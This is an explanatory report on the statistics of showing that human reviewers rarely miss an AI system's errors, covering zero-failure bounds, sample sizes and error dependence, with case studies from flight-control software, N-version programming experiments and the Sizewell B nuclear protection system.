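# Statistical limits on showing that human reviewers rarely miss an AI's errors

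## What must be shown and how many observations it takes

Human review is one of the most common safeguards for automated systems. An AI system drafts a document, reads a scan or recommends a decision, and a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. Developers and operators who must argue that such a system is safe often count the reviewer as a layer of protection. They expect the AI to make some errors and the reviewer to catch most of them. Engineers call a structured argument that a system is safe, together with its evidence, a safety case.

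The protection a reviewer adds depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch an error when this particular AI makes one. The safety case therefore requires the reviewer's record on this AI's errors. A general record does not give that probability, because even a career record of finding 98% of mistakes covers many kinds of mistakes from many sources. This AI's errors may be rare, and they may also be ones that people find hard to catch. Statisticians in medicine and engineering have long had methods for bounding the probability of rare failures, and the same methods determine how many observations a claim about a reviewer requires.

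### The four probabilities

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI system to draft dosing instructions, and a pharmacist reads every draft before it goes to a ward. Some drafts contain a wrong dose.

- The AI error rate, p, is the probability that the AI fails on a case drawn from real use. In the pharmacy it is the share of drafts with a wrong dose.
- The conditional miss probability, q, is the probability that the reviewer misses the problem, given that the AI has failed on that case.
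- The joint failure probability is the probability that the AI fails and the reviewer misses it on the same case. It equals p times q.
- The comparison miss rate, h, is the probability that the reviewer misses a problem in comparable cases where the AI did not fail.

With p at 1% and q at 2%, a wrong dose reaches a ward in one draft out of 5,000. Multiplying p by q is always valid, because q refers only to drafts that the AI got wrong. Using a measured h in place of q is valid only under independence, which means that q equals h and knowing that the AI failed doesn't help predict whether the reviewer will miss.

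The meaning of h depends on how the pharmacy arranges the work. In one arrangement, the pharmacist and the AI separately check the same prescription for a dangerous drug interaction, and either may miss it. Any interaction is there whether or not the AI flags it, so q is the pharmacist's miss rate on interactions the AI missed, and h is the pharmacist's miss rate on interactions the AI caught.

A pharmacist can miss a much larger share of the drug interactions that an AI missed than of interactions overall. Suppose 90% of interactions are plain and the AI and the pharmacist each miss 1% of them, while the other 10% are obscure and each misses half. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind. Each then misses 5.9% of interactions overall, but the pharmacist misses about 43% of those the AI missed and 3.6% of those it caught. If their misses were independent across all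 interactions, 0.35% would escape both, but in this example 2.5% do. The overlap arises because the obscure interactions are hard for both, even though neither influences the other.

In the other arrangement the person checks the AI's output, as with the dosing drafts. Here h needs a more careful definition, because a draft in which the AI made no error contains nothing to miss. A comparable case has to be a draft with a wrong dose from another source, such as a trainee, an older system, or a tester who planted the error in a correct draft. It should resemble the AI's errors in drug type, size of mistake, page layout and the pharmacist's workload. How closely to match is a matter of judgement. An assessor who matches on everything that makes an error hard to see will find q and h nearly equal by construction, while one who matches loosely may be comparing subtle errors with obvious ones.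 For a safety case, the useful comparison group is the set of cases used to estimate the argument's miss rate, since the open question is whether that rate also holds for the AI's own errors.

### A run of errors without a miss

In the best possible test result, the pharmacist reads n wrong drafts and catches them all. The observed miss rate is then zero, but q may still be above zero. The result does give an upper limit on q, called the zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure probability compatible, at a stated confidence, with seeing no failures in n trials.

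The derivation is short. The probability of catching one wrong draft is 1 − q. If the drafts are independent trials, the probability of catching n in a row is (1 − q)^n. This falls as q rises, so a long run of catches is improbable for a careless reviewer. Set the probability at 5% and solve for the largest q that could still have produced the run:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, and therefore q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

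Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is close to 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in medicine with a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. They found that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in the most informative series and 12 in 100 in the least. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice on the basis of one such series. They also showed that the approximation is close even in small samples. At n = 20,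 it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

The formula can be rearranged to give the number of AI errors the reviewer must catch without a miss to justify a given claim about q. This number is the logarithm of one minus the confidence level, divided by the logarithm of the detection probability, rounded up. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) derived this version in *Pass-Fail Testing* at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for instruments that detect contraband, and a reviewer of AI outputs is a detector in the same sense. The last column below assumes that the AI errs on 1% of its outputs.

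| Claim about q | AI errors caught with no miss, 95% confidence | The same, 99% confidence | Outputs needed at p = 1%, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | 44 | 2,900 |
| below 1% | 299 | 459 | 29,900 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 299,500 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 3 million |

Showing a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many observations, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many again. Gilliam and colleagues noted this imbalance and warned that very strict requirements lead to "impossibly large numbers of pass-fail tests". They advised anyone who needs such a requirement to look for another method of verification.

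### What the 95% refers to

A statement such as "q is below 0.1% with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 0.1% refers to the pharmacist's future misses, while the 95% refers to the procedure that produced the bound. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, states that the procedure yields a bound that covers the true failure probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. If many hospitals each tested a pharmacist whose true q was exactly 0.1%, about one in twenty of those pharmacists would review 2,995 wrong drafts without missing one.

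So the figure does not mean that the pharmacist catches 95% of errors, or that there is a 95% probability that this pharmacist's q lies below the bound. To make the second claim, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution that describes what she believed about q before the test. Cook shows in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* that a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives almost the same bound, 3/n, but other priors give different bounds.

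The bound is not a best estimate of q either. People often estimate q as 1/(n + 1), as if the next trial will be the first failure. Scholz calculates that this figure, read as an upper bound, carries only about 63% confidence. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, object that this estimate treats a record with no failures almost exactly like a record with one, and so can misdirect money and attention. The 3/n rule can cause the same problem. Drug regulators have companies use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that no trial participant suffered, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* this can make an effect look more common than it is. After 300 catches out of 300, the data do not rule out a q of 1%, but they give no reason to think that q is 1%.

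Scholz raises a further difficulty, which grows as the claimed bound gets smaller. Someone who claims with 95% confidence that q is below 0.01% has used a procedure that can fail one time in twenty, and the data cannot show whether it failed this time. The 5% chance of a wrong bound is 500 times the 0.01% probability in the claim. An assessor can raise the confidence level by collecting more observations, as the table shows, but as far as Scholz knew in 2007, no research had addressed how to weigh the two risks against each other.

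Some authors use a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. This raises the upper limit for zero events from 3.00/n to 3.69/n, according to *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table from Hanley's teaching pages. The choice is only a matter of convention, but two safety cases that both report "95%" may have used different conventions.

### From AI errors to AI outputs

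The n in these formulas is the number of AI errors, not the number of outputs, so a study needs far more than n outputs when errors are rare. If the AI gets 1% of its drafts wrong, the pharmacy has to review about 300,000 drafts to find 2,995 wrong ones. Someone also has to establish the correct dose for every draft, independently of the AI and the pharmacist. At the same error rate, a team that reviews 3,000 drafts tests q only about 30 times. Even if the pharmacist catches every error, that result supports only the claim that q is below 10%.

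Measuring q takes more drafts when the AI makes fewer errors. If its error rate fell to 0.1%, collecting the same 2,995 errors would take about three million drafts.

Bounding the joint failure probability directly, by counting wrong doses that reach the ward, takes about as many drafts as bounding q. With p at 1%, claiming that q is below 0.1% amounts to claiming that joint failures occur in fewer than one draft in 100,000. The zero-failure formula then requires 299,572 drafts without a joint failure, compared with 299,500 by way of q. The figures agree because bounding q takes about 3/q errors and each error takes about 1/p outputs to find. The total is 3/(p × q), which is also the number the rule of three gives for an event of probability p × q. Direct measurement avoids checking rejected drafts, but this saves little work because the pharmacist approves nearly all drafts at these rates.

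Measuring joint failures directly takes the same number of outputs for a given target, however the work is divided between the AI and the reviewer. An operator with only test results to go on needs about 300,000 outputs to show that fewer than one in 100,000 ends in joint failure, whether the AI is poor and the reviewer excellent or the reverse.

Another plan is to bound p and q in separate tests and multiply the bounds. Two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence, since either may fail. In practice the product also tends to be pessimistic, because it combines the worst case for both. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as a tool for comparing medical interventions, and similarly objects that combining its bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. Separate tests are useful when p is easy to measure and many known AI errors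 are available, but they don't reduce the number of errors the reviewer must be shown.

### When the reviewer does miss one

A good reviewer may still miss one of 2,995 errors, which raises the bound on q but leaves it usable. The table on Hanley's pages gives one-sided 95% limits of 4.74 expected events after one observed event and 6.30 after two, so the bounds on q become about 4.7/n and 6.3/n. *First time seeing a rare event*, by Cook, also gives an upper limit of 4.7/n for a single event, but it uses a two-sided Bayesian interval, so the match with the one-sided figure is partly coincidence.

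A single miss weakens the evidence more noticeably in a small test. Gilliam and colleagues consider a detector that succeeds in 29 of 30 trials. In this report's notation, that result supports q below 15% with 95% confidence, q below 10% with 81%, and q below 5% with only 44%.

Requiring a perfect record also fails many reviewers who deserve to pass. Suppose the claim is that q is below 0.1%, and the pharmacist's true q is a third of that. Her chance of catching all 2,995 errors is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37%, so she fails the test nearly two times in three even though the claim about her is true. To have a 95% chance of passing without a miss, she would need a true q almost sixty times smaller than the claimed bound. Scholz advises the experimenter to run the trials and "hope for the best" in the same example of 3,000 trials for a bound of 0.1%.

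A longer test that allows some misses gives good reviewers a better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones to pass. The figures below are for the claim that q is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | AI errors needed (approx.) | Chance that a reviewer with a true q of 0.033% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 86% |
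| 10 | 16,960 | 97% |

The assessor must choose the row before the test begins. Suppose she plans for 2,995 errors with no misses, sees one miss, and only then decides to continue to 4,740. A reviewer whose true q is exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly accepting the claim from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

### The price of testing for dependence

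Bounding q directly takes many AI errors, but when miss rates are small, bounding it through h takes even more. The miss rate h is often easy to measure, because errors from other sources may be plentiful and a tester can make more of them at will. A safety case could use h in place of q if it showed that the reviewer does no worse on the AI's own errors. Showing this requires comparing the two miss rates, and that comparison needs the additional AI errors.

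The usual way to plan the comparison is to choose a significance level and a power. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference, when none exists, one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that does exist, and 80% is the customary target. With equal groups, the number of faulty cases needed in each is approximately

7.85 × [q(1 − q) + h(1 − h)] / (q − h)²,

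where 7.85 comes from the chosen level and power.

If the pharmacist misses 10% of the AI's errors and 5% of comparable ones, the test requires about 430 faulty drafts in each group. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the ratio is the same but each group must have about 23,500. At an AI error rate of 1%, collecting the AI's group alone would take about 2.35 million outputs. But if the pharmacist catches all of 1,497 AI errors, that is enough to bound q below 0.2% without a comparison group. An operator with enough data to detect a doubling at these rates could therefore have measured q many times over, and once q is known, the safety case doesn't require h.

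Assessors who run the comparison anyway, with the errors they happen to have, will usually find no significant difference, which is weak evidence of independence. With 100 faulty drafts in each group and true miss rates of 10% and 5%, the test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 in each group and rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the expected counts are two misses and one. An exact test would need about six misses against none to show a significant difference, so a null result was almost certain from the start. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT* describes the same problem in drug research, where a trial can fail to "prove" that a drug causes a rare harm when the sample is too small to give 80% power.

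To give positive evidence of independence, the assessor would instead have to fix in advance how much dependence the safety case can tolerate, such as a q no more than twice h, and then show that the data exclude anything worse. Even if independence were perfect and both rates were 0.1%, the assessor would need roughly 26,000 faulty cases in each group to exclude a doubling with 95% confidence and 80% power, and a q 1.5 times h would remain possible.

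### What the formulas take for granted

Every number above depends on assumptions about how the observations were generated, and a long run of successes does not make up for a false assumption.

The test cases have to be representative, because the relevant q is an average over the mix of errors that the AI makes in real use. Suppose that nine in ten wrong drafts have a misplaced decimal point, which the pharmacist always spots, and that the tenth has a subtle error, which she misses 10% of the time. Her q is 1%. If a test collection over-represents the decimal points, its zero-failure bound may be correct for the collection but too low for the ward. The unit of observation also has to match the claim. Cook, answering a reader who asked about proofreading, pointed out that 200 clean sentences and 200 clean pages both give a bound of 1.5%, but the first is on a probability per sentence and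 the second on a probability per page. Similarly, a miss rate per line of a dosing draft is a poor guide to the rate per draft.

Trials must be independent of one another, which is a separate requirement from independence between the reviewer and the AI. Suppose the 3,000 wrong drafts come in 300 batches of ten near-identical errors, and the pharmacist catches either all of a batch or none of it. The evidence is then worth only 300 trials, and the bound on q is 1% rather than the 0.1% calculated from the raw count. Milder clustering, such as many readings by the same few reviewers, also loosens the bound, but by less.

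The AI, the pharmacist and the working conditions must all stay the same. Gilliam and colleagues require a constant detection probability throughout the test and warn that their kind of estimate may otherwise be meaningless. Even an upgrade that improves the AI can break this condition. For the pharmacist above, p and q are both 1%. If a new version of the AI eliminates every misplaced decimal point, p drops to 0.1%, but only the subtle errors remain, and q rises to 10%. Wrong doses still reach the ward once in 10,000 drafts. An operator who multiplied the new p by the old q would wrongly report a tenfold gain in safety.

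Finally, the ground truth must be accurate enough to support the claim. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling evidence on the harms of treatments, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events when it reports none. In the pharmacy, an auditor who tends to miss the same errors as the pharmacist will leave those errors out of the count. If the audit finds nearly all the errors that the pharmacist catches but only half of those that she misses, the measured q is about half the true one.

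An auditor can also err in the other direction by marking correct drafts as errors, and these false misses can far outnumber the real ones. Among 300,000 drafts with p at 1%, about 297,000 are correct. If the auditor wrongly marks one in a thousand of these as errors, this creates 297 apparent misses where the pharmacist was right to approve the draft. At a true q of 0.1%, there would be about three real misses. Rechecking every apparent miss would remove the false ones, but it would not recover a real miss that the first audit had passed as correct.

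## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion requirement

Commercial aviation has one of the strictest numerical safety requirements in engineering. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which means that none should be expected during the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that model. Engineers usually interpret this as fewer than one failure per billion hours of flight (10^-9 per hour). According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a critical system that just meets this requirement has a probability of about 0.1 of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years. They thought the requirement reasonable because an airliner has many such systems, but they doubted that anyone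 could show that a complex flight-control program meets it.

A program fails because it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. In principle, it fails on that input every time. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that failures still occur at some rate per hour, because nobody can predict the order in which the weather, the pilots and the sensors will supply inputs.

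According to the draft that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the guidelines for certifying airborne software set no numerical target for software because the available methods could not estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. The guidelines prescribe good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, it must also cover failures caused by design faults.

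### How long the tests would take

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated the required test time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a program whose failure probability must not exceed 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, or 10^-10 per hour. A program at that limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Running several copies at once divides the average wait by the number of copies.

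| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

This limit is ten times stricter than 10^-9 failures per hour. At 10^-9, the expected wait for one failure falls to about 114,000 years with one copy running and 11 years with 10,000. But Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Observing one failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate. The zero-failure bound requires three billion hours of running without a failure to show a rate of at most 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence.

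In practice, developers test a program, fix the fault behind each failure and test again. Reliability growth models are meant to estimate the latest version's failure rate by extrapolating from this improvement, without a long test of that version. Butler and Finelli tried this on program A1, one of six from an earlier experiment. A1 failed on 98% of its inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. The failure probabilities lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, along which each fix cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

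At ten inputs per second, the mission target is 2.78 × 10^-15 failures per input. The fitted line drops below that rate after 23 bugs are removed. But testers find a bug only when it causes a failure, and under the model the 23rd would cause one about once in 10^14 inputs. Finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

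For A1, the model reduces the 1.14 million years of plain testing by a factor of only about three. Even that reduction assumes that a trend seen in six points continues for another eleven orders of magnitude. To get below a target failure rate, testers have to remove bugs that cause failures at close to that rate, and each of these bugs takes nearly as long to appear as a failure of the finished program.

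Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had been tested for 22 times the mean time to failure it had reached, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault may be. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini therefore describe a conservative policy of treating the program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since the latest fix.

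### What a failure-free test justifies believing

Littlewood and Strigini also asked, more directly, how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing if it has run for t0 hours without failing.

Let λ be the program's failure rate per hour. A program with rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λt0), so a failure-free test counts against high values of λ. To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they gave every positive value of λ equal weight. After the test, the weights are proportional to e^(−λt0). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over these weights gives

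probability of surviving a further t hours = t0 / (t0 + t).

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. For even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

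A similar formula applies to a reviewer, with errors in place of hours. If every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally credible at the start, a pharmacist who has caught n AI errors in a row will catch the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 catches, she has roughly an even chance of catching all of the next 300.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was built. They therefore calculated what an assessor must believe beforehand if 1,000 hours of testing without a failure are to convince her that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. She had to start with a probability of 45.8% in one example and 49.9% in another, so in both cases she already had nearly all the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

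Passing a short test is weak evidence of high reliability because mediocre programs usually pass too. A program that fails on average once in a million hours passes a 1,000-hour test 99.9% of the time. A program that fails a hundred times as often, once in 10,000 hours, still passes 90% of the time, so a pass barely helps to distinguish the two.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that the development method's record, the obvious other source for the strong prior belief, gives little help either. If a method has met its target on all n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

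### Writing the program more than once

Engineers hoped to get around these limits with redundancy, which had worked well for hardware. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification. The programs receive the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input.

If the versions fail independently, each with probability p, the system fails with probability about 3p². Butler and Finelli give an example in which p is 10^-6 per run and the programs run once a second. Under independence, the probability of a system failure in one hour is about 10^-8. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, so assuming independence could make the estimate up to a million times too low.

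Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, although their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Cost also discouraged its use, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), large language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

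Researchers can test independence directly when programs fail often enough. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs to one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, already tested on several million cases.

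Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would have caused more than one failure. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

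The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. If version 8 stands for the AI and version 20 for the reviewer, the conditional miss probability q is 100%. The comparison miss rate h, which is how often version 20 failed on inputs that version 8 handled correctly, is 0.06%. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

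Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

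### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, not N-version programming as they understood it. They said the experiment lacked development standards, its acceptance test was too short, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. A UCLA study with six versions had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

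Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests were only an entry condition, in addition to the programmers' own testing. They also pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, although quite different faults can cause the coincident failures that defeat a voting system. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Researchers including Kelly did test for it in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, and they also rejected it.

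The reply did not settle whether a stricter development process would reduce coincident failures. Knight and Leveson said that no controlled experiment had compared development processes in this way, and they acknowledged that all these studies used students rather than professional programmers. The programs in their experiment were also small, at most about 1,000 lines, and they warned in their original paper that the result might not extend to other applications.

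They also did not claim that extra versions are useless. Systems of three versions from their experiment failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail on the same input even when the teams that write them have no contact. They considered all the programs that different teams might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

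If a program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x), two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. If the programs failed independently, the probability would be just the square of the average. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are more difficult than others, and joint failures are then more common than they would be under independence.

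Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the average failure probabilities of programs written with methods A and B, respectively. The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative when inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other.

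Suppose 1% of inputs are hard under each method. A program fails on a tenth of the inputs that are hard for it and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail on | Covariance | Chance that B fails, given that A has failed |
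|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 input in 10,000 | 0.000099 | 10% |
| half | 1 in 20,000 | 0.000049 | 5% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| none | no inputs | −0.000001 | 0% |

The individual failure rates are the same in every row, so testing A and B separately can never show which row describes them.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible, in which a single program failed with an average probability of 0.0002. A majority-vote system would need 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10^-9, compared with the five that independence predicts. They had no data on real distributions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the variance in difficulty is hard to estimate and describes Eckhardt and Lee's model as essentially conceptual. The model explains why failures should be expected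 to be dependent, but not how strong the dependence is in a particular system.

### Measuring the joint failure rate directly

Someone has to measure the dependence, and Butler and Finelli's central argument is that this brings back the original testing problem. For two versions, they split the joint failure probability into two parts:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + [P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)].

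Testers can estimate the product of the two versions' failure probabilities fairly easily, because each version fails much more often than both fail together. The term in brackets accounts for dependence between the versions, and it contains the probability that both fail together. That probability is not multiplied by any small factor, so an error in estimating it carries over in full to the result.

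A three-version system fails whenever two of its versions fail together. If the system's failure probability must be below 10^-9, the probability that any given pair fails together must also be below 10^-9. Showing this directly would take as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same target.

Butler and Finelli considered whether a general model could predict joint failures from quantities easier to measure. Independence is one such model, in which the term in brackets is always zero. Any alternative would have to hold at the very low failure rates where engineers want to use it, and checking this would mean testing many multi-version systems for more than 100,000 years each. They thought it possible but very unlikely that someone would find a better formula.

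They also showed that a long test can mislead. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would occur at around 10^-10 per hour, but suppose the true rate is 10^-7. In 100 years of continuous testing, the expected number of joint failures is about 0.09, so there is a 92% chance of seeing none. Testers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would understate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of about 300.

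An experiment can therefore refute independence only when joint failures are common enough to observe, as they were for Knight and Leveson. Such an experiment can also support independence, but applying that result to much more reliable programs is extrapolation. When joint failures are too rare to observe, seeing none is consistent with independence, but also with enough dependence to make the system unacceptable. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could disprove a model of dependence for extremely reliable software but could never confirm it.

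### Ways around the limit

Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Their estimate of 1.14 million years is for a program that handles ten inputs a second, and so has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. If the program handled one input a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 months. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. The exception does not help with flight control, where the input rate is high and engineers can do little to reduce it. Slow systems also tend to do more computing per input, and someone still has to determine whether each output is correct.

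Another possibility is to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, without estimating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any.

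Some software turns out to be extremely reliable in service. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite an estimate of 4 × 10^-8 potentially safety-related failures per hour for some control and monitoring systems. They also cite a tentative analysis of FAA records that put the failure rate of some avionics software between 10^-6 and 10^-8. Such records accumulate only after deployment, so they cannot justify the decision to deploy that software.

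In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reconsidered their argument about 20 years after writing it and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but those tests depend on the equipment that runs them and on the oracle, the method that decides whether each output is correct. If an oracle accepts one in a thousand wrong outputs as correct, this has little effect when failures are common. But if it errs on the same inputs as the program, it can miss the failures that the test is meant to find, however long the test runs.

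They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper. Other authors had cited it for a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, but the paper had never proposed one. How strong a claim engineers can support depends on the system and the available evidence. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in each claim. They would also treat a proof as evidence that a program may have no faults, which is particularly useful when one of two protective channels may be fault-free. Where the evidence falls short of a requirement, they thought society could accept a less strict one, but should decide this openly, as a question of acceptable risk.

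### From software versions to an AI and its reviewer

Butler and Finelli's decomposition applies directly to human review. The joint failure probability p × q equals p × h plus p × (q − h), where the last term is the effect of dependence. An operator cannot determine the size of that term from p and h alone, and so still needs to measure q or count joint failures directly.

The difficulty model fits best when the person and the AI judge each case separately. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer is much like a second programming team, and she and the AI may both struggle with the same faint tumour. Knight and Leveson's programs never saw one another's outputs, but a pharmacist who checks an AI's draft sees its answer, and a plausible wrong dose may lead her into an error she would not have made alone. This adds a source of dependence between their errors that the difficulty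 model leaves out.

Testing is harder to speed up for people than for software. An operator can run 10,000 copies of an AI system at once, but each reviewer is a different person whose attention varies over the day. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss an AI error in fewer than one output in a million, they must process about three million outputs without missing an error. At five minutes per output, that is 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person. No one can prove that a reviewer meets a specification either, because no formal description of a person's judgement exists.

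Many claims about reviewers are much less demanding than the aviation requirement. A safety case may need only a miss rate q below 10%. A test of ordinary length can support or refute that claim, because misses are common enough at that rate.

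## Nuclear reactor protection and the limits of failure-free testing

A reactor protection system monitors the plant continuously but rarely has to act. When a coolant pipe breaks or a pump fails, the system must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Engineers call each of these events a demand and rate the system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. A human reviewer's q is similar, since the reviewer's skill matters only when the AI has already failed. Nuclear requirements are much less strict than aviation's one failure in a billion hours, and testing can realistically show that a system meets some of them.

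### What the evidence supported at Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England. Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, describes its two protection systems. A computer-based primary system protects against all faults, and a secondary system without computers covers the more likely ones. The primary system's software has about 100,000 lines of code.

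The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the UK regulator at the time, refused to let the software operate until the utility, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from prototype to finished product. The British Computer Society thought the program too long and complex to be completely reliable. In an open letter reported by The Independent, it suggested upgrading the secondary system. The inspectorate answered that its assessment already covered the letter's safety issues, and Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993).

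The software was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 10^-4 per demand. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that the experts agreed that the evidence supported 10^-3 but not 10^-4. A second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that 10^-3 was enough. The evidence came from the development process, intensive testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The static analysis was the largest ever attempted, but it could not handle some of the more complex code. The tests did not reproduce the mix of demands expected in operation, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. The 10^-3 figure was therefore an expert judgement, and it was acceptable because the plant had other protection besides the software.

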